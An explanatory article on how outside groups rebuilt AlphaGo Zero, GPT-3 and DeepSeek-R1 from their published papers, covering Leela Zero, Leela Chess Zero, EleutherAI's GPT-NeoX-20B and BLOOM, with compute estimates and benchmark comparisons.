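# Open reconstructions of frontier AI systems from their published descriptions

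## What it means to rebuild an AI system from its paper

An open reconstruction of an AI system is a new system that outsiders train to match an existing one, using its developers' published description. AI companies often publish a paper about a leading system but withhold the program, the training data or the finished system, and other groups then try to reach the same result. They did so after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described the Go program AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, after OpenAI described the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and after the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The time these rebuilds took and how closely they matched the originals help show how much a company gives away when it publishes a paper and withholds the rest.

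### Weights and training

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Developers start with random weights and run the network on examples, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Trott explains in *How a model got its weights* that a language model is the result of a very long series of these updates, each meant to improve its prediction of the next piece of text. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they can restart from it if the run goes wrong.

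Anyone with the final weights can run the system without training anything, but the code alone provides only an untrained network. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of Leela, a rebuild of DeepMind's Go program. Leela's code came without trained weights, and computing them became a community effort.

Because the starting values are random, two runs of the same code on the same data end with different weights, and the resulting models can behave differently too. *PolyPythias*, a set of 45 training runs of small language models, was made to study how much results vary with the random seed, the number that fixes the starting values. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The larger models' predictions diverged and then converged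 again late in training, while the smaller models' predictions never reconverged. A rebuild can therefore match the original's behaviour but not its weights, and part of any gap in test scores may be due to chance.

### The three originals

AlphaGo Zero learned by self-play, producing its own training data by playing games against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program started from random moves and after three days won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind published a long methods section and some game records, but neither the code nor the weights.

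GPT-3 is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It was ten times the size of any earlier model of its type, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that it could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. OpenAI let customers use it through an API, an online interface that returns the model's text while the weights stay on the company's computers. OpenAI did not release the weights, the training code or the dataset it had assembled.

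DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, a simple program can score the attempts. *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, in Science News, describes a scheme in which a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. DeepSeek applied this method directly to its own base model to produce R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1 went through further stages that made its reasoning readable and its answers useful outside mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero, R1 and six smaller models, but did not release the training code or data.

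| Original | Training code | Training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | no | some game records | no |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | no | no | no, use through an API only |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | no | no, samples later in 2025 | yes |

The purpose of a rebuild depends partly on whether the original model's weights are available. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, so outsiders who wanted a similar model had to train one. DeepSeek did release R1's, and anybody with enough hardware could run the model the same day, so the groups that retrained it mainly wanted to learn how to reproduce its training.

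### What a paper can carry

Training requires code, data, hyperparameters, compute and the work of skilled people. Hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before or during training, are the easiest of these to print in a paper. Brown and colleagues include a table of eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). DeepSeek's later article in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, likewise gives the learning rate, the number of attempts per question and the number of training steps. But even a long list can be incomplete. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues print the formula that guides AlphaGo Zero's search and explain how they tuned the search settings, but they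 do not give the value of the constant in the formula that sets how readily the search explores unfamiliar moves.

A paper's equations and description of the parts let a competent reader write a program that should do the same thing as the original, but the reader then has to check whether it does. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, estimate that source code and final weights from DeepMind would have cut the cost of replicating its results by several orders of magnitude. They show no calculation, and most of that saving would presumably come from the weights, which let others check how well a program plays but not test how it was trained.

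A paper can describe a dataset but can't include all of it, so the people rebuilding GPT-3 had to gather a comparable amount of text themselves. Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero instead required a working program and enough chips to generate the data, because the 4.9 million games in its three-day run came from the program itself. Tanksley and Wunsch think this is why outside efforts took off only after AlphaGo Zero, since the earlier AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of expert human games that was hard to get.

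Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. A paper can at most report how much was used, and anyone rebuilding the system has to find the chips. GPT-3's paper has an appendix on compute. AlphaGo Zero's paper lists 64 graphics processors for updating the network but not the number of machines that played the training games. In *ELF OpenGo*, which describes Facebook's rebuild, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) suspect that those machines accounted for the largest share of the compute, so outsiders could not work out the total.

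That leaves tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that researchers have but don't state in their paper. It includes knowing which warning signs to ignore and which bug usually causes a given symptom. Teams can also lose track of how they built their own system. An early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Tian and colleagues decline to describe that version in detail because they changed the code during training and the model is no longer reproducible, so an outsider could not have rebuilt it from a paper either.

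### Three results that all go by the name of replication

People use "replication" for quite different outcomes. The most demanding is strict replication. Ben Cottier set exact criteria for it in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies he researched in 2022. The new model must have the same architecture as the original, be trained from random weights, and perform within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.

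When Cottier wrote, Meta's OPT-175B (May 2022) was the only model that had replicated GPT-3 by this test. It barely passes, with average accuracy about 2% below GPT-3's on the 14 benchmarks for which both models had results. Cottier calls the threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and says he chose it partly because Meta's paper described the two models as comparable. Because he set the threshold with OPT-175B in mind, the fact that OPT-175B passes adds little to Meta's own assessment. The test is still useful as a fixed standard for judging other projects.

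This test fits the other two originals less well. A Go program's strength is measured against opponents rather than by accuracy on a benchmark, and it varies with hardware and thinking time. Nobody outside DeepMind can set up a match against AlphaGo Zero. Tian and colleagues therefore write that their model is "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's. The obstacle with R1 is its architecture, which has 671 billion parameters. A group that applies DeepSeek's method to a smaller base model fails the test whatever its score, even if it has recovered the method completely.

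A looser result is a comparable system, which is similar in kind and ability but has its own design. Cottier places BLOOM and Tsinghua University's GLM-130B, two large language models from 2022, in this category. He considers them similar to GPT-3 but not replicas, although he thinks GLM-130B is probably better than GPT-3. The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to use such a system, but it matters for judging a paper. A team that departs from the published design has shown that it can build a good model, but the published design may have contributed little to that success.

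The third result is a distilled copy, a model trained on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can match a score with little compute. DeepSeek's engineers used R1 to generate 800,000 samples and trained smaller open models on them. The expanded text of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two models of 32 billion parameters. The one trained on R1's outputs solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, while the other, trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no help from R1, solved 47.0%. So a distilled copy can come much closer to the original than a rebuild made without the original's outputs, but its success is no evidence that the paper contains enough to repeat the training.

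Real projects do not always stay in one class. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the volunteer project Leela Zero at various points also trained on data from ELF OpenGo's stronger networks, which probably sped up its learning. The original systems may themselves have learned from other systems' outputs. In January 2025, the press reported that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the referees of its Nature article that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. But DeepSeek also acknowledges that some web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A later team using a different crawl of the web would start with a slightly different base model,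 and a list of settings would not show the difference.

### Why a rebuild is slow, and how anyone could know

Two years passed between GPT-3's paper and OPT-175B. Such a delay has four possible causes. The rebuilders may know what to do but have to wait for chips or money. The paper may omit a detail, and they lose time trying values for it. They may lack tacit knowledge, so that runs fail even with the right settings. Or hardly anyone may have wanted to rebuild the system. These causes are hard to distinguish because money can help make up for the others. A group with a large budget can pay for failed runs and learn from them what the paper left out.

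Lack of interest can explain why a lab has not built a system, though it is easy to overlook. Cottier concludes that before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build such a model, and lacked only the insight that it would be so useful. If he is right, the most valuable information in the GPT-3 paper was that the approach worked.

There are several kinds of evidence on these causes, and none is sufficient alone. Project records, such as code repositories, forum threads and release announcements, give firm dates and often show what people were stuck on, but the surviving records mostly come from projects that made progress. Cottier knew of only two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3: OPT-175B and GPT-NeoX, a project of the volunteer collective EleutherAI. A group that priced the hardware and gave up would not appear in such a count, so the records are a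 poor guide to how often discouragement or a lack of compute stopped a rebuild before it began.

Engineers are more candid in training logs, because they write them before they know how the run will end. The logs record machine failures, restarts from checkpoints and loss divergences, where a model's error rises sharply when it should fall. But they can't be compared with logs from the original system. Without OpenAI's log of GPT-3, nobody can tell whether its engineers had the same problems and knew how to fix them, or never had them.

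An ablation is an experiment that changes or removes one part of a method and measures the effect, and it is the only evidence here that isolates a cause directly. If an ablation shows that a missing setting makes no difference, its omission cannot explain a slow rebuild. Few groups can afford to repeat a full training run for each setting, so ablations are usually run on smaller models, where the results can mislead. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain on AIME in early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but worked at 32 billion and above. Someone who had run only the small trials could have wrongly concluded that the method didn't work. Yet the same paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, against 7.9% for the ordinary chat version of that model. Size therefore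 cannot be the whole explanation, and a negative result at small scale may depend on the choice of base model.

Retrospective estimates are attempts to quantify how many months and dollars each cause accounts for, which no log or experiment does. Cottier's are best read as the informed judgement of one careful outsider. They are based on about 500 hours of research and exchanges with some 30 experts, and he warns that the ranges often span an order of magnitude and that many of his conclusions rely on argument and intuition.

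Documentary evidence of outside help includes authors' replies to questions, leaked files and hiring records. A reply that supplies a missing value shows that the paper omitted it and that the rebuilders wanted it, but we can only guess how long they would have needed without it. Engineers' private conversations are rarely documented, so a rebuild with no recorded help may still have had some.

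## Leela Zero: a volunteer rebuild of AlphaGo Zero

Leela Zero is an open-source Go program. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto wrote it in days from DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero, and volunteers trained it on their own computers between November 2017 and February 2021. Both the programming and the training can be dated because they worked in public.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to control more of it than the other. A position offers roughly 250 moves, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), far too many for a program to check every line of play. AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network to pick out the lines worth checking, and it trains the network on the results of that search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General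 Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the procedure for AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess, and explain where AlphaGo Zero differed. AlphaGo Zero's version has five steps:

1. The network takes a position as input and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who is winning.
2. The program searches ahead from the position 1,600 times. Each time it follows a promising line of moves to a position it has not yet examined and runs the network on it.
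3. The program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its estimates come closer to the actual results of the games.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins at least 55% of them, it takes over the production of training games.

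In step 2, the search follows the move with the highest score. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper on a later program called KataGo, gives the score as:

V + c × P × √(total tries) ÷ (1 + N)

V is the average estimated chance of winning in the positions the search has already reached through the move. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and "total tries" is the total for all moves from the same position. A move with a high P starts with a large second term, which shrinks as N grows. The search therefore tries moves with a high P first and keeps returning only to those that lead to good positions. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and it is the value missing from the AlphaGo Zero paper.

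Step 4 reduces an error with three parts:

(z − v)² − π · log p + k‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it, so the first part penalises errors in that estimate. The second part penalises the network for giving a low probability (p) to moves that the search tried often (π). The third penalises large weights (θ), and k sets the strength of that penalty. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so training the network to match the search improves it. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

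### Seventeen hundred years on one graphics card

Pascutto had the right background for the job. His chess program Deep Sjeng had won two world championships, and he had already written a Go program, Leela, which used human games and hand-written knowledge. On 20 October 2017, two days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, he told a mailing list for Go programmers that he had rebuilt the full network from the paper. Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, then worked out how long it would take to repeat DeepMind's 40-day run on a single consumer graphics card, a GTX 1080 Ti:

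- The card processed positions in batches of 8, and 2,000 batches took 93 seconds.
- One move needs 1,600 evaluations, or 200 batches, which takes 9.3 seconds. The paper gave 0.4 seconds for DeepMind's machines.
- A game of about 200 moves therefore takes 1,860 seconds, or 31 minutes. The average length was Pascutto's guess.
- DeepMind generated 29 million games. At 31 minutes each, they would take 54 billion seconds, or about 1,700 years.

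He had first expected the training to take about seven years on one graphics processor, because the paper listed 64 of them and a run of 40 days. His new estimate was more than 200 times as long, and he asked people on the mailing list to tell him that he had missed "a factor of 100 or more somewhere".

His arithmetic was sound, but the 64 processors only updated the network, and the paper left out the machines that played the games. Sorin Gherman, another member of the list, pointed to a Reddit post that estimated the hardware at thousands of TPUs, the chips Google designs for neural networks. Pascutto noted that the post did not explain the number, but that it seemed to come from a calculation like his own. By the next day he was using an estimate of more than 1,500 TPUs for self-play.

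The published figures for AlphaGo Zero's shorter, three-day run lead to a similar number. Its 4.9 million games, at 200 moves each and 0.4 seconds a move, amount to about 12.4 years of play. Fitting that into three days takes about 1,500 machines. If each machine held four TPUs, as the one DeepMind used for matches did, the run used about 6,000 TPUs. That December, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero had used 5,000 TPUs to generate its games. This was a different run, but it suggests that the outsiders had the right order of magnitude. DeepMind's omission could have misled someone planning a rebuild by a factor of several hundred, but readers of the paper corrected it within a day or so because they could roughly derive the missing figure from the published ones.

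The calculation also showed that playing games would take far more time than training the network. Pascutto's card could carry out the 1,000 updates between two saved networks in about four and a half hours. Testing the new network over 400 games would take it eight and a half days. He suggested ending a test early once the result was clear, but nearly all the time would still go into playing games.

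People on the list then looked for ways to reduce the computation. Álvaro Begué suggested a network with 20 blocks (small groups of layers) instead of 40, and 128 channels (the values each layer computes for every point on the board) instead of 256. Computation grows in proportion to the number of blocks and to the square of the number of channels, so these changes cut it by a factor of about eight. Pascutto proposed 400 search steps a move instead of 1,600, which cuts it by another factor of four. Together, the changes reduce the 1,700 years to about 53.

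That was still too much for one person, so he proposed sharing the work among volunteers. He expected about 10 people, or 80 with luck. Even in the reduced version, ten cards would have needed more than five years to play 29 million games, so when he hoped for "some results in a few months", he meant a weaker program trained on fewer games. He didn't know how much weaker the cuts would make the program. But he thought starting small would lose nothing, because the volunteers could keep every game and use them all to train a larger network later.

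### The volunteers' run

| Date | Event | Time since DeepMind's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2017 | Pascutto has rebuilt and timed the network | 2 days |
| 25 October 2017 | He releases the program | 1 week |
| 10 November 2017 | Volunteers start training, with a network of 1 block and 8 channels | 3 weeks |
| Early April 2018 | Leela Zero beats Chinese professionals online | 5½ months |
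| 28 April 2018 | It finishes third in an AI Go tournament in Fuzhou, China | 6 months |
| 24 May 2018 | Pascutto is "sure" that it has surpassed humans | 7 months |
| 4 April 2019 | Last release of the program | 17½ months |
| 15 February 2021 | The training server closes; the last network has 40 blocks and 256 channels | 3 years 4 months |

The Leela Zero project page calls the program "a fairly faithful reimplementation" of the system in the paper, but Pascutto deliberately changed the network's input. AlphaGo Zero's network receives 17 grids of ones and zeros, which show where each player's stones stood over the last eight turns and whose turn it is. Pascutto noticed that this design made the edge of the board slightly easier to detect when Black was to move, so he added an eighteenth grid to correct the imbalance.

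The paper also omitted the rule for scoring a move that the search has never tried, and which therefore has no average V. In his first messages, Pascutto remarked that the original AlphaGo paper had omitted this detail as well. Leela Zero's rule starts from the value of the current position and subtracts a penalty. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, AlphaZero handled untried moves differently. The difference did not stop Leela Zero from learning.

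Otherwise Pascutto kept close to the published method, though he was not convinced it was the best. In *Announcing lczero*, a forum thread from January 2018, he explained that he wanted to avoid "endless discussions" about which improvements to adopt. Testing a change to an ordinary chess program takes a few thousand quick games, but nobody could repeat the whole volunteer run for each proposal. Because the paper had already set out a method, a group of strangers could agree to use it without testing it first.

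Volunteers installed a small program that downloaded the current network, played games in the background and sent them to the server. In the European Go Federation's interview *Gian-Carlo Pascutto* (2018), Pascutto said he had expected about 10 people to take part, but over 500 generally did. Xinhua's *One man's Go program looks to remake AlphaGo Zero* (2018) reports that about 500 people connected each day, with never fewer than 200 connected at once. With cards like Pascutto's, 200 people could have played 29 million games of the reduced version in about three months. This estimate is rough because the volunteers' cards varied and the network kept growing, but it is consistent with the program beating professionals after five months. Pascutto thought the project was probably "several hundred times slower" than DeepMind.

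Starting with a small network and enlarging it saved a lot of computation. If computation is proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, running the first network once took about one forty-thousandth as much as running the last. Early games are close to random whatever the size of the network, so the volunteers could use small networks for that stage. Learning was still slow in the first 10 to 15% of the run, which *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* attributes partly to bugs.

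In April 2018, Leela Zero played professionals in matches arranged by the Go platform Yike Weiqi and beat many of them, including national champions of China. Xinhua adds that it also made some very amateurish mistakes. In May, Pascutto said that it had surpassed humans. He based this judgement on its results against strong professionals and cited no formal match against the world's best players.

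By then the project had a much stronger rival in ELF OpenGo, which Facebook had released with its trained weights on 2 May 2018. Facebook (2018) reported that ELF OpenGo had beaten Leela Zero in 198 of 200 games, with 50 seconds a move for each side. The company had first announced a score of 200 to 0 and corrected it a day later, after finding that its set-up had given Leela Zero less time than intended. The result does not refute Pascutto's claim, since both programs could have been stronger than any human.

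The last Leela Zero networks tested for *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* were much stronger than ELF OpenGo. But they had trained partly on games generated by Facebook's networks, and they had 40 blocks, twice as many as ELF OpenGo's. Their strength is therefore not independent evidence of what volunteers could achieve from the AlphaGo Zero paper. The April 2018 wins are better evidence because Facebook had not yet released its networks.

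### The same code applied to chess

In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. On 9 January 2018 Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, announced a chess-playing version of Leela Zero's code, which became Leela Chess Zero.

The result was easier to check in chess than in Go. In their 2019 case study of both volunteer projects, Tanksley and Wunsch point out that strong conventional chess programs were available to everyone, while Go had no reliable standard of comparison once AlphaGo had surpassed the best humans. DeepMind also reported that training took hours for chess, compared with 40 days for AlphaGo Zero, so the volunteers could hope to finish sooner.

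But those hours depended on 5,000 TPUs. When Linscott announced the project, he had not yet set up a training server. His laptop examined about 1,200 positions a second, using a network that needed roughly 1/64 of the computation of AlphaZero's. AlphaZero examined 80,000 a second. *Leela Chess Zero*, an article on the chess site ChessBase, said that anyone who accepted DeepMind's challenge would have to find computing power that a single person could hardly supply, and turn the paper into working code. Linscott avoided most of the coding difficulty by starting from Pascutto's program.

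The volunteers trained the chess program much as they had trained Leela Zero. They uploaded games to a server, and after several tens of thousands of games the project trained a new network, which replaced the old one if it played better. In April 2018 Leela Chess Zero entered the lowest division of the Top Chess Engine Championship, where its only win in 28 games came when its opponent crashed. That same month it beat a grandmaster for the first time. The Lichess report *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes several blitz games that Tang lost, one after he ran low on time in a position he could have defended and another after he blundered a piece. These were individual fast games in a longer match, so they don't show that the program was stronger than Tang overall.

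In August 2018 the project ended one long training run and started again from random play. Leela Chess Zero's *Training run reset* (2018) records that the organisers considered going back to the old run and spent more than a day adjusting the training settings before the new network behaved as expected. The volunteers' computers generated no games in the meantime. Other programmers, led by Alexander Lyashuk, rewrote the playing program to make it faster.

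In February 2019, thirteen months after Linscott's announcement, Leela Chess Zero won the championship's knockout cup without losing a game. It also reached the final of the main competition that month and lost to Stockfish by 50½ points to 49½. In May it beat Stockfish in the next final by 53½ to 46½, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. These results confirm DeepMind's central claim about chess, that a program could learn from its own games to play as well as the best conventional programs. They test the first AlphaZero paper less cleanly, because the volunteers had also used further details that DeepMind published in December 2018.

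### Where the time went

Pascutto had a program ready for others to run within a week of DeepMind's announcement, and the volunteers started training two weeks later. He built the network from DeepMind's paper in two days, so Tanksley and Wunsch's claim that DeepMind had withheld the architecture of its network is wrong for AlphaGo Zero. They argue more convincingly that rebuilding a system is hard but much easier than inventing it. They also consider a rebuild without the original code stronger confirmation than one with it, which makes sense because a rerun of DeepMind's program could repeat any error hidden in the code.

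The programming went quickly partly because Pascutto had years of experience with game-playing programs and knew which parts of the paper to question. A newcomer with the same paper might have needed months. Neither Leela Zero nor Linscott's project provides evidence of how many, because Linscott was also an expert and reused Pascutto's code.

Generating the games took far longer. Both projects were still producing them more than a year after they had working code, and Leela Zero's volunteers continued for over three years. Some of that time went to bugs and restarts, and some to improving a program that was already very strong, so not all of it should count as time needed to match AlphaGo Zero. Still, Pascutto had correctly identified the main obstacle in his first calculation. Volunteers could help with it because each computer can generate games without waiting for the others.

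Facebook used the same published method with more hardware and trained a stronger player than Leela Zero in less time. The main run of its ELF OpenGo project took about 16 days on 2,000 graphics processors, whereas Leela Zero needed months to reach professional strength. The comparison is not controlled, since Facebook also had its own engineers and code, and Pascutto told the European Go Federation that Facebook's effort had "followed Leela Zero rather closely".

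## EleutherAI and BLOOM: open language models modelled on GPT-3

Training a language model of GPT-3's size is harder to divide among volunteers' computers than playing games of Go. The model does not fit on one chip, so developers split it across many, and the chips have to exchange results at every training step. Anyone who wanted to rebuild GPT-3 therefore needed a large cluster in one place and software that could use it efficiently. Two open projects obtained both. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, released a model with 20 billion parameters in February 2022. Later that year, BigScience, a research collaboration with more than 1,200 registered participants, released BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters.

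### What the GPT-3 paper gave its readers

Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 mostly by reference to GPT-2, OpenAI's earlier model. They kept its architecture except for the attention, the mechanism that relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to the ones before it. In alternate layers, GPT-3's attention covers only part of the preceding text. The largest model has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, meaning that it represents each token as 12,288 numbers. They trained it on 300 billion tokens, about 3.2 million per update.

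Someone rebuilding GPT-3 could leave out the new attention pattern at little cost. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, the design study for BLOOM, use this formula for the calculation needed to process one token:

2 × (12 × layers × width² + layers × context × width)

Context is the number of tokens the model can process at once, which is 2,048 for GPT-3. Restricting attention reduces only the second term, which is smaller than the first by a factor of 12 × width ÷ context. That factor is 72 for GPT-3, so restricting attention could save at most about 1.4% of the calculation. EleutherAI and BigScience both used ordinary attention throughout.

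The training data were a more serious gap. Brown and colleagues list five sources and the share of training examples drawn from each. Filtered web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplied 60%. Pages collected by following links supplied 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and Wikipedia 3%. They also give the size of each source and explain that the better ones appeared two or three times during training. But they describe the book collections, which held 67 billion tokens, only as "two internet-based books corpora", so a reader could copy the proportions but would not know which books to look for.

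The main text of the GPT-3 paper has only a few sentences on how OpenAI divided the model among its chips. OpenAI split individual matrix multiplications as well as the stack of layers, and trained on V100 graphics processors (GPUs) in a cluster that Microsoft provided. Engineers could learn from this which two methods to combine, but OpenAI did not release its training code, so outsiders had to find or write software that did so efficiently.

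### The Pile and EleutherAI's first models

EleutherAI began in July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper, to produce a public replication of the model. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They were unpaid and worked on a chat server that anyone could join. Some lost interest and delivered work late or not at all, which slowed projects.

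The group first assembled its own training data. *The Pile* (2021) describes 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, 14 of them new datasets. Filtered Common Crawl pages make up 18% of the mix, compared with 60% for GPT-3. The rest includes scientific papers, court opinions, patents, computer code, books and subtitles. Models the size of GPT-2 did better in many domains when trained on the Pile than on Common Crawl text.

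In 2021 EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion. Phang and colleagues say each was the largest public English model of its type when it came out, excluding an 11-billion-parameter model that did worse than much smaller ones. The group used different training software for GPT-Neo and GPT-J, then built a third codebase for its 20-billion-parameter model, all of which took far more work than reading GPT-3's table of settings.

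BigScience's design study gives some idea of how much the missing data mattered. Le Scao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, using GPT-3's settings with small changes. They tested it on 27 English tasks, where guessing would score 33.3%. Their model averaged 43.5%, and GPT-Neo's version of the same size averaged 42.9%. OpenAI's Babbage, which they assume is the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, averaged 45.3%. They think the 1.8-point gap between their model and Babbage most likely comes from the data, but they could not check because GPT-3's dataset is "neither publicly available nor reproducible". OpenAI has not confirmed that Babbage is that model, so the gap could also reflect some later change to it.

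### GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI's largest model has 44 layers and a width of 6,144. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the group took many of the model's settings from the GPT-3 paper because it could not feasibly train the model several times to tune them. The group used the same batch size as the largest GPT-3 model and chose a learning rate between those of the GPT-3 models with 13 billion parameters (1.0 × 10⁻⁴) and 175 billion (0.6 × 10⁻⁴).

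The main text of EleutherAI's paper gives this rate as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, which is outside that range, while the full configuration in the appendix gives 9.7 × 10⁻⁵. Anyone rebuilding GPT-NeoX-20B from the main text alone would have used a rate ten times too low. EleutherAI also published its code and configuration files, so a careful reader could catch the mistake.

Black and colleagues changed several other parts of the design. They encoded the order of words differently and trained a new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) to handle computer code better. They also ran two parts of each layer side by side instead of one after the other, which had made training 15% faster in earlier EleutherAI software. A coding error gave each layer two separate normalisation steps (which keep its numbers in a workable range) instead of the shared one the team had intended. They noticed too late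 to restart training, but small experiments later showed no effect on performance.

Black and colleagues also seem to have missed that the GPT-3 paper describes removing near-duplicate documents from the training data. They treat GPT-3 as one of two large models trained without this step, perhaps because OpenAI deliberately repeated its best sources. They trained their own model on the Pile without removing duplicates and went through some of it twice. The model's error on unseen text kept falling after the first pass, so the oversight may have done little harm.

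CoreWeave, a cloud company, provided the 96 A100 GPUs. The run lasted 1,830 hours, or about 11 weeks, and testing and evaluation took the equivalent of another 920 hours. Cottier estimates the compute at 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 30% of GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³. The paper's own figures suggest less:

- The model processed 150,000 batches of 3.15 million tokens, or about 472 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is 5.7 × 10²² FLOP.
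- The GPUs each performed 117 trillion operations a second. Over 1,830 hours, 96 of them would perform 7.4 × 10²², which can include repeated calculations that save memory.

The first method gives 3.15 × 10²³ for GPT-3, so on a like-for-like basis GPT-NeoX-20B used a little under a fifth of GPT-3's compute.

Black and colleagues tested their models and OpenAI's with the same software and without giving any worked examples. These are some of the results, in per cent:

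| Test | GPT-J-6B | GPT-3 Curie (about 6.7 billion) | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 Davinci (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (best ending) | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34.0 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6 | 7.6 | 68.0 | 58.0 |
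| Average of 16 language tests | 45.0 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 51.9 |

The sizes of OpenAI's models are again inferred by outsiders. GPT-J-6B's average is close to Curie's, and a single small test accounts for more than half of the difference. OpenAI offered no model near 20 billion parameters, but Curie and Davinci allow a rough comparison. If GPT-3's average rises by the same amount with each doubling in size, a 20-billion-parameter version would score about 48.5%. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 48.1%, after training on more than 1.5 times as many tokens as GPT-3. EleutherAI therefore came close to what OpenAI's method would probably have achieved at that size, and most of the gap between GPT-NeoX-20B and Davinci is due to scale.

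Both EleutherAI models were far better than Curie at subtraction, which Black and colleagues attribute to the amount of mathematics in the Pile, the models' training data. GPT-NeoX-20B did better than a public 13-billion-parameter model from Meta on 22 of 32 evaluations and worse on four.

All the models had to be tested with the same software, because comparing a rebuild's results with the numbers printed in the GPT-3 paper could have shown a gap of 20 points that had nothing to do with the model. In OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 scores 78.9% on HellaSwag and 64.3% on TriviaQA without examples, compared with 59.2% and 40.9% for Davinci in EleutherAI's tests. On LAMBADA the two figures differ by about a point or less. Differences in how the tests are set up and scored probably explain most of the larger gaps.

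### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

Cottier counts GPT-NeoX as a failed attempt to replicate GPT-3 and doubts that EleutherAI could have succeeded before February 2022. A former participant disputes this, saying the group had the means to train a model of GPT-3's size but chose not to, partly to avoid speeding up a race between AI developers.

The 96 GPUs EleutherAI used for GPT-NeoX-20B would not have been enough for a model the size of GPT-3. At the efficiency of that run, training a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens would have taken about 980,000 GPU-hours, or 14 months on the same hardware. Finishing in three months would have required between four and five times as many GPUs. Phang and colleagues thank several donors of compute and money, including Google's TPU Research Cloud and Stability AI, but do not say how much each gave or could have given.

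EleutherAI later got access to much more compute. *Pythia* (2023) describes a set of models that the group trained for research, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained two versions of each and then had to train them all again, using 544,280 A100-hours in total, more than half of what a model of GPT-3's size would have taken. This shows that by 2023 the group was willing to use a great deal of compute on small models, though it doesn't establish how much compute the group could have obtained in 2021, when it was planning GPT-NeoX-20B.

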